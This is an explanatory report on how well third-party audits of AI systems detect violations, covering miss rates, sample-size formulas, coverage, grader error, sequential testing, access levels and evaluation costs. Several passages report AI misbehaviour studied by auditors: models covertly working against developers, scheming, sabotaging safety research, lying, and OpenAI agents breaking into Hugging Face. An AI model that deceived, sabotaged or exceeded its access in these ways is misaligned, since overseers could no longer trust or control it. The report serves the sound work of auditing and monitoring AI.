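# Detection power and cost in third-party audits of AI systems

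## What does a third-party AI audit check, and what counts as a miss?

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, by an outside organisation. The auditor runs tests, reads documents and sometimes interviews staff, then reports to people who cannot look for themselves. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have long done comparable work in other industries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains do.

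An auditor misses a violation when it passes a system that breaks the requirement being tested. How often this happens depends partly on the auditor's budget and time, and partly on how much the developer lets the auditor see. The miss rate can also affect how developers behave, since a company has more reason to comply if it expects the auditor to catch violations.

### The parties and the forms of audit

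Every audit involves a developer, the company whose system or claims are being examined; an auditor, whom many people in the field call an evaluator or assessor; and the people who rely on the report. For Brundage and colleagues, these are users, policymakers, investors and insurers. Under their proposed scheme, the developer's board and in some cases a regulator see the full report, while outside readers may get only a summary or a redacted version.

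In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) call evaluators independent only if they can use their own judgement about methods and results, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access. An auditor from outside the company is therefore not necessarily independent.

Audits currently take four main forms. One is the invited audit, in which a developer asks outsiders to carry out a particular exercise, usually on terms the two sides negotiate each time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, ran one in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A footnote in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that a company could silently leave the process at any time.

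In a commissioned audit, the developer hires and pays the auditor. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe this as the usual arrangement for third-party audits of algorithms. Among the large AI developers, the most likely current example is Anthropic's work with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives no payment terms, so it doesn't confirm that Anthropic pays Faculty.

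An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to that of an employee. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a METR team, which has six members according to CNA. In governmental audits, public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and CAISI with finding safety issues that developers then addressed.

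One audit can fit two of these descriptions, and readers cannot tell from the label who pays for it. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment for the work, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

### What the auditor checks

An audit may check a measured property of a system, a claim about the developer's safeguards, or whether the developer follows a policy it has stated. Brundage and colleagues call measuring properties "evaluation" and confirming a specific claim "verification". They count both as part of a full audit of a leading developer.

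CAISI's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek is an example of measurement. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, classes it as fact generation, because the auditor produces new evidence by testing. In evidence analysis, the auditor instead weighs existing evidence, much of it from the developer. Buck thinks the two kinds of work require different enough skills that one organisation need not do both.

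An audit can also test a claim about safeguards. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has agreed to do work of this kind at OpenAI, where a team of six will spend four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes the question of whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable, where subversion means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will also assess whether OpenAI's existing safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers' intentions. If OpenAI claimed that its safeguards would detect such a model, and they failed to do so when tested, that would be a violation even if no model had yet tried to work against its developers.

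Adherence to policy has the shortest track record of the three. For example, a developer might promise to run a given set of tests before each release, and an auditor would check the files to see whether it did. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has put forward third-party compliance reviews, but Buck still lists them as a proposal.

What counts as a miss depends on how the requirement is worded. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe) which held that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concluded that the evaluation results did not justify the claim. For instance, the tests of situational awareness covered far less ground than their number suggested. This is a violation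 if the requirement is that the developer has adequate evidence for what it claims, but not if the requirement is that the model lacks these abilities, since a badly supported claim can still be true.

Two other cases resemble misses. A violation that begins after the audit is not a miss, but someone who reads the report months later may be just as badly misled. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An auditor may also find a violation that the public never hears about. Transluce, for example, cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings. Such a finding would be a detection for the committee but would have the same effect as a miss for everyone else.

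### Misreporting, and violations nobody knows about

A violation is a breach of the audited requirement, whether or not the developer knows of it. Misreporting is narrower. It occurs when the developer states that a system or practice meets a requirement but knows, or could easily find out, that it does not. The definition includes what the developer could easily find out so that it cannot escape the charge by declining to look.

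Suppose a developer says its model refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent. If its engineers saw the model comply during testing, the developer is misreporting. If the model complies only when asked in a language nobody thought to test, there is a violation but no misreporting. The person who gets the instructions is equally dangerous in both cases, so an audit that looks only for misreporting would leave much of the risk in place.

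An audit that looks only for honest mistakes would fail, because developers also have reasons to cut corners. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside auditing because developers cannot fully anticipate what their systems will do, and because the companies that judge whether a release is safe are also competing on speed and market position.

The two problems call for different evidence. When the developer is honest, its own records and staff are the auditor's best source. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the part of an Anthropic risk report which argues that the risk of catastrophe from AI models automating research and development is very low. According to the review, METR had access to five passages redacted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and responses to more than two dozen questions. An outsider with this material can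 notice a gap in the reasoning or a test that does not support its conclusion, but the material offers much weaker protection against a false answer, since the party under review supplied it. Similarly, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, a computer log that the provider controls may be protected from tampering by the AI agent it describes, but not from tampering by the provider.

Brundage and colleagues use this difference to define four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception as well as error. They placed the best practice of January 2026 at the lowest level and considered the upper two not yet feasible. If that assessment is right, a clean report from even a good audit still depended considerably on the company's honesty.

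### Detection power, miss rate and false alarm rate

Detection power is the probability that an audit finds a violation when one exists. The miss rate is the probability that the audit passes a violation, which equals one minus detection power. The false alarm rate is the probability that an audit reports a violation when none exists. The example below illustrates all three with invented numbers. An auditor examines 100 systems, 10 of which violate the requirement.

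| | Auditor reports a violation | Auditor gives a clean report | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| System violates the requirement | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| System meets the requirement | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

Detection power here is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and the miss rate is 40%. The false alarm rate is 5 out of 90, about 5.6%. The account has to include both error rates, because an auditor could reach 100% detection power by reporting a violation every time.

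Someone who relies on a report has a different question from the auditor's. The auditor's miss rate concerns systems that violate; the reader has a clean report in hand and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. Of the 89 clean reports, 4 are wrong, or about 4.5%. Before the audit the reader should have put the chance of a violation at 10%, so the clean report has cut it by a little more than half. (Reports of a violation are shakier than they may look: only 6 of the 11 are correct.)

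The general rule follows from the same counting. If a share *v* of systems violates the requirement, detection power is *d* and the false alarm rate is *f*, then the share of clean reports that are wrong is

*v*(1 − *d*) / [*v*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*)].

The 4.5% figure therefore depends on *v* as well as on the auditor. If half the systems in an industry violate, about 30% of the same auditor's clean reports will be wrong. Nobody knows *v* with any confidence for a new kind of AI risk, and the other two rates can be much worse than in the table. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports an experiment in which auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 benign ones.

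### Why a weak audit and a strong one can produce the same report

With the same 100 systems and 5 false alarms, the reliability of a clean report depends on how many of the 10 violations the auditor finds. A strong auditor finds 9 violations and issues 86 clean reports, of which 1 is wrong. A weak auditor finds only 1 violation and issues 94 clean reports, of which 9 are wrong. That is 9.6%, barely below the 10% the reader started with. Both auditors would write that they examined the system and found no violation, and an auditor who never opened a file could sign the same report.

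Detection power is the chance that an audit would find a violation if one existed, and a single clean result does not establish it. A reported violation is easier to check because the auditor can point to the harmful output or the missing test record, and others can try to reproduce the finding. Checking a clean report requires repeating the search, and most readers lack the access to do that.

The same test result can be strong evidence about one danger and almost no evidence about another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system with prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour. If a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful output, the result favours the hypothesis that the model is acceptably safe over the hypothesis that it misbehaves twice as often, but how strongly depends on how rare the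 harm is. If the worse model would produce harm on 1 prompt in 100, the clean result shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of about 14. If it would do so on 1 prompt in 1,000, the factor is about 1.3, and at 1 in 100,000 the odds barely change. These figures assume that the prompts act as roughly independent trials, which may not be true of real test sets.

The factor of 14 explains why Kaur does not conclude that such tests are useless. Kaur compares them with drug trials. Early drug approvals treated the absence of harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, medicine came to require trials large enough to detect the harm in question, so a clean trial supports a claim only in proportion to its power.

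An AI audit report can partly help readers with this by describing the conditions of the work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days on site and acknowledged having to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. A reader who knows this can discount the findings, but nobody can convert days on site or documents seen into a miss rate without further evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for something closer to a miss rate. They want the report to print a detection figure alongside the rate of false flags wherever someone has measured an auditor's performance.

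Without such a figure, a developer that wants a clean report can get one from a weak auditor, probably for less than a strong auditor would charge. Its customers and insurers would have trouble telling the two auditors' reports apart.

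## What makes an audit likely to find a violation that is there?

An auditor can often calculate detection power before running any tests. It depends on how often the fault appears, how reliably the grader recognises it and how many trials the auditor runs. It also depends on the share of possible faults that the tests can reach, which limits detection power however many trials the auditor runs.

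### Seeing a rare fault at least once

Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to a share *r* of prompts. A single prompt fails to show the fault with probability 1 − *r*. If the prompts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chances for the next, all *n* of them fail to show it with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Detection power is what remains:

power = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

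For 95% power, the chance of missing the fault, (1 − *r*)ⁿ, must fall to 0.05. When *r* is small, this takes about *n* = 3/*r* trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A fault that appears on 1 prompt in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials to detect, and a fault on 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

The table gives miss rates that Kaur calculated for tests of three sizes. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight public test suites in Kaur's comparison has 2,100.

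| Share of prompts that show the fault | Miss rate, 520 prompts | Miss rate, 2,100 prompts | Miss rate, 10,000 prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

If an auditor tests 520 prompts for a fault and never finds it, they can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than 1 in 174 prompts of the kind tested.

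An audit that runs too few trials can easily make a fault seem absent. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model's tools failed randomly at preset rates. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, with 50 trials in each of 30 test conditions, the expected number of conditions with no failure was 28.5. The actual number was 30. On a graph of the pooled results, this absence of failures would look the same as an effect that had really disappeared.

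The formula also applies when each trial is an interview. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors select pieces of a developer's research and question the people responsible, to see whether they understand work that AI systems may have largely done. If a quarter of the pieces would fail, the paper's table lists 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The formula gives the same number, since 1 − 0.75¹⁷ is 99.2% and 16 audits fall just short of 99%. If only 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits.

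Bodkin and colleagues assume that auditors choose pieces of research at random and that failures are independent. Their figures are for finding at least one failure, but a single failure does little to distinguish a developer with a serious problem from one with a small problem. Even if only 5% of the research would fail, seventeen audits would have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure.

Trials in model testing are often not independent either. Test writers tend to produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others from the same template. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation among them. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the power to detect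 a 1-in-1,000 fault drops from 95% to roughly 59%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation. When an expert attacker adapts each question to the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

Such a campaign can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts, because *r* depends on the testing procedure as well as the model. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to do the same, if unsafe models produced harm on 1 prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, the factor would be only 1.5.

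An auditor can measure how often a procedure detects a dangerous ability by running it on a positive control, which is a model known to have that ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. Results from a positive control would give readers of clean reports something close to the measured miss rate they lack, but would overstate the auditor's power against a system that behaves differently under test.

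### Graders that overlook faults

An audit misses a dangerous output if the grader marks it as safe. If a fault appears in a share *r* of trials and the grader recognises it a share *s* of the time, each trial reveals it with probability *rs*, and 95% power takes about 3/(*rs*) trials. A 1-in-1,000 fault therefore takes about 3,000 trials with a perfect grader and 6,000 with one that catches half the faults. In the comprehension audits, the power of 17 audits would fall from 99% to 94% if auditors recognised only 60% of failing teams, and they would need 29 audits to reach 99% again.

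This assumes that the grader's mistakes are random. If an automated grader never recognises a certain kind of fault, more trials only produce more outputs that it will pass.

The calculation also assumes that every flag is correct. In 3,000 trials with an expected 3 real faults, a grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 100 will produce about 30 false flags, so someone has to check about 33 flags in total. Kaur points out that a grader strict enough to flag borderline answers raises the measured rate of harm and can make a rare category detectable in a test of practical size. But it also produces more flags to check and leads to arguments about which borderline answers are violations.

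### Faults that the tests cannot reach

Coverage, *C*, is the share of the ways a violation could show itself that the tests are able to reach. In the simplest version, each violation is either within reach, where the earlier formula applies, or out of reach, where no trial will ever show it. Detection power becomes

power = *C* × [1 − (1 − *rs*)ⁿ].

As *n* grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1 and power approaches *C*. If the tests cover 70% of the possibilities and the grader is perfect, 3,000 trials give 66.5% power against a 1-in-1,000 fault. Ten times as many trials give 70%, and a million would give no more. Extra trials can't detect faults in the other 30%, such as the model that explains nerve agents only in an untested language.

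Kaur's comparison of test prompts with real use suggests that coverage can be poor. Prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another common set of harmful requests, were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to 9,089 queries from real users. The comparison included only ordinary use. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

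An auditor can estimate how often new kinds of failure will turn up, even ones nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for estimating how many animals belong to species that nobody has yet seen. Roughly, if many kinds of failure have appeared only once, many more are probably still to come. The adapted method puts an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid even if the tester checks it after every session.

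A test of the method used 5,001 real sessions with AI coding agents. A language model found concrete failures in some of the 1,033 lowest-scoring sessions, and these failures were grouped into 538 kinds. At most about a fifth of sessions contained a failure, so the chance that a session would reveal a new kind was never much above 20%. Certifying that this chance had fallen below 10% still took 3,045 sessions on average, though broader categories would have lowered that number. The 10% limit applies to how often new kinds of failure appear, not how severe they are, so an undiscovered kind could still be catastrophic.

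Li and colleagues also tested a potentially cheaper arrangement, in which an automated grader labelled every session and a reliable grader checked a random selection. The number of reliable labels fell from 3,045 to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. By these figures, the arrangement saves money only if a reliable label costs more than about 2.7 times as much as running a session, before counting the cost of the automated grader. The guarantee holds only if every real failure has some chance of reaching the reliable grader. Otherwise, failures that the automated grader consistently misses would lower coverage without anyone noticing.

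Testers can sample tasks in proportions that differ from real use and weight the results to correct for the difference. Li and colleagues require the ratio between the two proportions to be known and to stay below a fixed limit. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of task that users bring but the test never includes.

### When the failure rate is never zero

Seeing a fault once proves a violation only if the requirement is that the fault never happens, but many requirements are about rates. If a developer claims that its model gives harmful answers to 1% of some class of requests, one harmful answer is consistent with that claim. The auditor has to decide whether the true rate is higher than 1%.

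Let *p*₀ be the claimed rate and *p*₁ the higher rate that the auditor wants to detect. For a false alarm rate of 5% and detection power of 80%, the standard approximation is

*n* ≈ [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]².

The 1.645 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.842 from the power. Telling a true rate of 2% from a claimed 1% takes about 790 trials, compared with about 2,830 if the true rate is 1.5% and about 10,600 if it is 1.25%.

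Each time the gap halves, the auditor needs nearly four times as many trials, because random error in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. The increase here is slightly less than fourfold because results vary a little less when the true rate is 1.5% than when it is 2%.

Even an auditor who chooses queries carefully may still need many of them to detect a small difference. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) proves this for a different kind of audit, which tests whether a model does anything that a mixture of other models could not reproduce. In its simplified model of behaviour, the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, even when the auditor picks every query, and in the worst case detecting a difference takes no fewer queries than measuring it.

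Comparing two models is harder than comparing one model with a fixed claim, because both measurements contain random error. Kaur calculates that an auditor needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, with the same false alarm rate and power as above. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the power is 22.6%, so an auditor would usually miss a halving or doubling of the harm rate.

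With the number of trials fixed, the auditor can make fewer false alarms only by missing more violations. In 790 trials, a model at the claimed 1% will produce about 8 harmful answers on average, and a model at 2% about 16. Actual counts vary around these averages and the two ranges overlap, so the auditor must choose a cut-off. The table shows the exact error rates for four possible choices.

| Auditor reports a violation at | False alarm rate (true rate 1%) | Miss rate (true rate 2%) |
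|---|---:|---:|
| 13 or more harmful answers | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| 14 or more | 3.1% | 28.9% |
| 15 or more | 1.5% | 38.5% |
| 16 or more | 0.7% | 48.6% |

An auditor that fears a dispute with the developer might well prefer the last row, because it would almost never accuse a compliant company. But it would also pass nearly half of the models whose harm rate is twice what the developer claims. Keeping the false alarm rate at 1% and power at 80% would take about 1,220 trials instead of 790.

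### How far queries and computing power can replace access

These formulas apply to an auditor who can run trials and recognise a violation in the results. Some violations leave few traces in a model's outputs, and developers are often reluctant to show auditors anything beyond those outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not even query the main model involved. They also measure how much an auditor gains from more access, queries or computing capacity, and whether one can replace another.

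A small neural network, called a probe, simulated the auditor. For each of three audit tasks, probes were trained on examples with known answers, then tested on examples they had not seen.

| | Fairness estimation | Manipulation detection | Lie detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
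| Systems audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries the auditor could use | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Between 1 and 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 for each language model |
| Size of probe (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the model's numerical scores (word probabilities, for language models). Further levels added the model's hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output.

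Goyal and colleagues ran every combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times, varying the data and the random starting points. Some of their charts show only the best of the 64 runs on the test data. This makes the method look better than it would in a real audit, where the auditor would not know which run to trust.

Queries and computing capacity mattered most for estimating fairness. The gap between groups was measured on a scale from 0 to 1. More queries cut the average error in estimating it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Larger probes cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while more access to the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's predictions alone were enough for an accurate estimate.

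This fits the formulas for rates. The fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the main difficulty in estimating it is random error. An auditor could estimate it by subtracting one average from the other, without a neural network, so some of the benefit of larger probes may come from the researchers' choice of method.

To test manipulation detection, Goyal and colleagues had the simulated developer answer a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the model's prediction but leave its confidence about the same. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

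A probe that saw only the prediction scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, so this violation was outside the auditor's coverage. Averaged over the other settings, the numerical score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly at the higher levels of access. Larger probes rarely helped.

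The benefit of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In an earlier version, the developer did not match the model's confidence and often returned responses the model was unsure about, so the numerical score alone was enough for almost perfect detection.

**Lie detection.** The researchers used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In these transcripts, models judged whether statements were true, sometimes after being told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly.

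Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts made up for some of this access, but not all of it. Probes averaged an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035.

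The averages combine models with very different results. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. Full access raised those scores by 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. Mistral was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. If a rule set the required level of access based on tests on Gemma, an auditor of Mistral could have too little.

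The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, models under pressure from a harmful request gave a different answer from their usual one. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral in that setting, which is no better than guessing. For probes with access to hidden layers, training on more transcripts slightly lowered average performance on new kinds of lies. The researchers suspect that these probes learned details peculiar to the lies they were trained on.

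AUROC can be roughly converted to detection power if the probe's suspicion scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, which the study does not establish. At a false alarm rate of 5%, an AUROC of 0.98 would then mean catching about 90% of lies, 0.90 about 57%, and 0.67 about 15%.

### What small classifiers can show about frontier models

The classifiers in the fairness and manipulation tasks took five numbers as input and had three small hidden layers. They were small enough that the researchers could train thousands of them, calculate the right answers and repeat every combination of resources, which nobody could afford to do with frontier models. The results are good evidence that the most useful resource depends on the audit question, and that extra queries cannot help when the outputs show no sign of the violation.

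These figures are unlikely to carry over to language models. A classifier's prediction is a single yes or no, which can completely hide that the input was switched. If a language model answered a different question, the text would often make that obvious, so an auditor with access to outputs alone might do much better than 0.50. But the researchers trained the manipulation probes on labelled honest and manipulated responses from about 1,050 similar models. An auditor of a frontier model has no such collection, and would have to train its probe on other models and hope that the results transferred.

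The lie detection results come closer to a real audit because they involve language models that people use. But they cover only four models, all with publicly available weights, and the lies used for training were ones the models had been told to tell. An auditor looking for deception in a new system would not know in advance what kind of lie to expect, so the average of 0.67 on new kinds of lies is probably a better guide to how well detection would work than the 0.99 on familiar kinds.

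## Which cuts in the cost of an evaluation weaken it, and which do not?

One trial can cost an auditor a fraction of a cent or several hundred dollars, so a sample size that costs little in one audit can be unaffordable in another. Some ways of saving money greatly reduce detection power, while others barely change it.

### What an evaluation spends money on

In *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected published costs for tests of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. The table adds AISI's own spending, reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, and that of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

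| What the money paid for | Cost | Reported by |
|---|---:|---|
| One attempt at one AISI cyber task, with up to 50 million tokens | about $10 on average, under $60 at most | AISI |
| One agent on GAIA, a test of general assistants | $8 to $2,829 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| One agent trying to replicate 20 research papers (PaperBench) | about $9,500 | Ghosh and colleagues |
| One model making one attempt at each of 68 open mathematics problems | about $20,000 | Epoch AI |
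| 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all | about $40,000 | Ghosh and colleagues |

Most of this cost is computing. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that running everything in the last row eight times to see how consistent the agents are would cost about $320,000.

Staff time is harder to price. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures one model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human time) that the model completes half the time. METR first arranges access, which for an unreleased model includes security controls. It then tries out scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, on a small set of tasks. Next it does about 1,000 runs, six for each task, and several people review any that look like cheating. The runs should in theory take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. An auditor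 with only three days could finish the runs but would have to skimp on elicitation or review.

Someone also has to write the tasks, and METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of its tasks, to measure how long they take a human. Cost figures for this work are scarce. The LessWrong commenter flying buttress used job advertisements to estimate that the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make, but this estimate is at best a rough guide.

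### Stopping once the evidence is sufficient

An auditor who fixed the number of trials in advance needed about 790 to distinguish a harm rate of 2% from a claimed 1%. The statistician Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that a tester who checks the evidence after every trial can usually stop sooner, with the same error rates.

After each answer in Wald's test, the auditor calculates the probability of the results so far if the model's rate of harmful answers is 2%, and divides it by their probability if the rate is 1%. Each harmful answer doubles this ratio, and each harmless one lowers it by about 1%, multiplying it by 0.98/0.99. For a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, the auditor reports a violation when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, and accepts the developer's claim when it falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. A model passes after 154 answers if all of them are harmless.

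If *d* is detection power and *f* the false alarm rate, the expected number of trials when the true rate is *p*₁ is approximately

[*d* ln(*d*/*f*) + (1 − *d*) ln((1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*))] / [*p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))].

This gives an average of about 490 trials if the true rate is 2%, and the matching calculation for a true rate of 1% gives about 430. The test takes longest when the true rate lies between the two, but at 1.4% the average is still only about 610. These averages are slightly too low because the formula assumes that the ratio lands exactly on a boundary. A single test can also run well past 790 trials, so the auditor needs some money in reserve.

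The saving depends on setting the stopping rule beforehand. If an auditor runs a fixed-size test but keeps checking the result and stops when it looks significant, the test will raise far more false alarms than planned.

### Choosing each test from earlier results

Wald's test assumes that every trial comes from the same source. Human testers usually choose cases based on earlier answers, for example by asking more chemistry questions after a bad answer about chemistry. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a test that allows this. It is anytime-valid, meaning the limit on false alarms holds however the auditor chooses the next case and whenever the auditor stops.

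The method treats an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with a notional stake of 1, bets that the system will do badly on some group of inputs, and reports a failure only if the stake reaches 20. If every sufficiently large group meets the required standard, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20, causing a false alarm, is at most 5%. Suppose the standard is 83% correct answers and the auditor bets that the true figure for one group is 63%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and each right answer by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76, so four wrong answers in a row at the start would take the stake past 20 and lead the auditor to report a failure.

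Zhou and colleagues improved on this basic bet in two ways. One version estimates the failure rate during the audit, so the auditor does not have to guess it at the start. The other spreads the stake over many possible starting points, because the auditor may need time to find the weak group. Combining the two gave the highest detection power.

The first experiment tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with a simulated system that did badly in chemistry. An auditor who knew the weak spot needed only about 15 to 25 answers to detect the fault. An adaptive automated auditor, which learned from each answer, found the fault more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan, which frequently passed the faulty system. The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes. Its agreement with human annotators ranged from 58% to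 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without being told what the categories were.

The method saves much less when the system is sound. Zhou and colleagues also test the opposite claim, that the auditor's strategy will find a failure within a set budget of cases. They prove that no valid test of this claim has more than a 5% chance of passing a sound system before the budget runs out. A clean report therefore almost always requires running the full budget of cases, and it is evidence about the system as a whole only if the auditor's strategy would have found a failure if one existed.

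The experiments also tested only for weak groups that made up at least 5% of cases, so they would miss a fault on 1 prompt in 1,000 unless it was part of a larger weak group.

### Smaller budgets for the model under test

An auditor can also save money by stopping each attempt early. In tests that AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular, about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so the lower limit would have saved a few dollars per attempt but missed those successes.

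The token limit also affects estimates of how hard a task a model can do, because models run out of tokens first on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. A test at the smaller budget would therefore support a developer's claim that its model could not do a day's work for a skilled attacker, even though a test at the larger budget would refute it.

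Some low limits on compute do not weaken an evaluation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gain from giving six models much larger compute budgets than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
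| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

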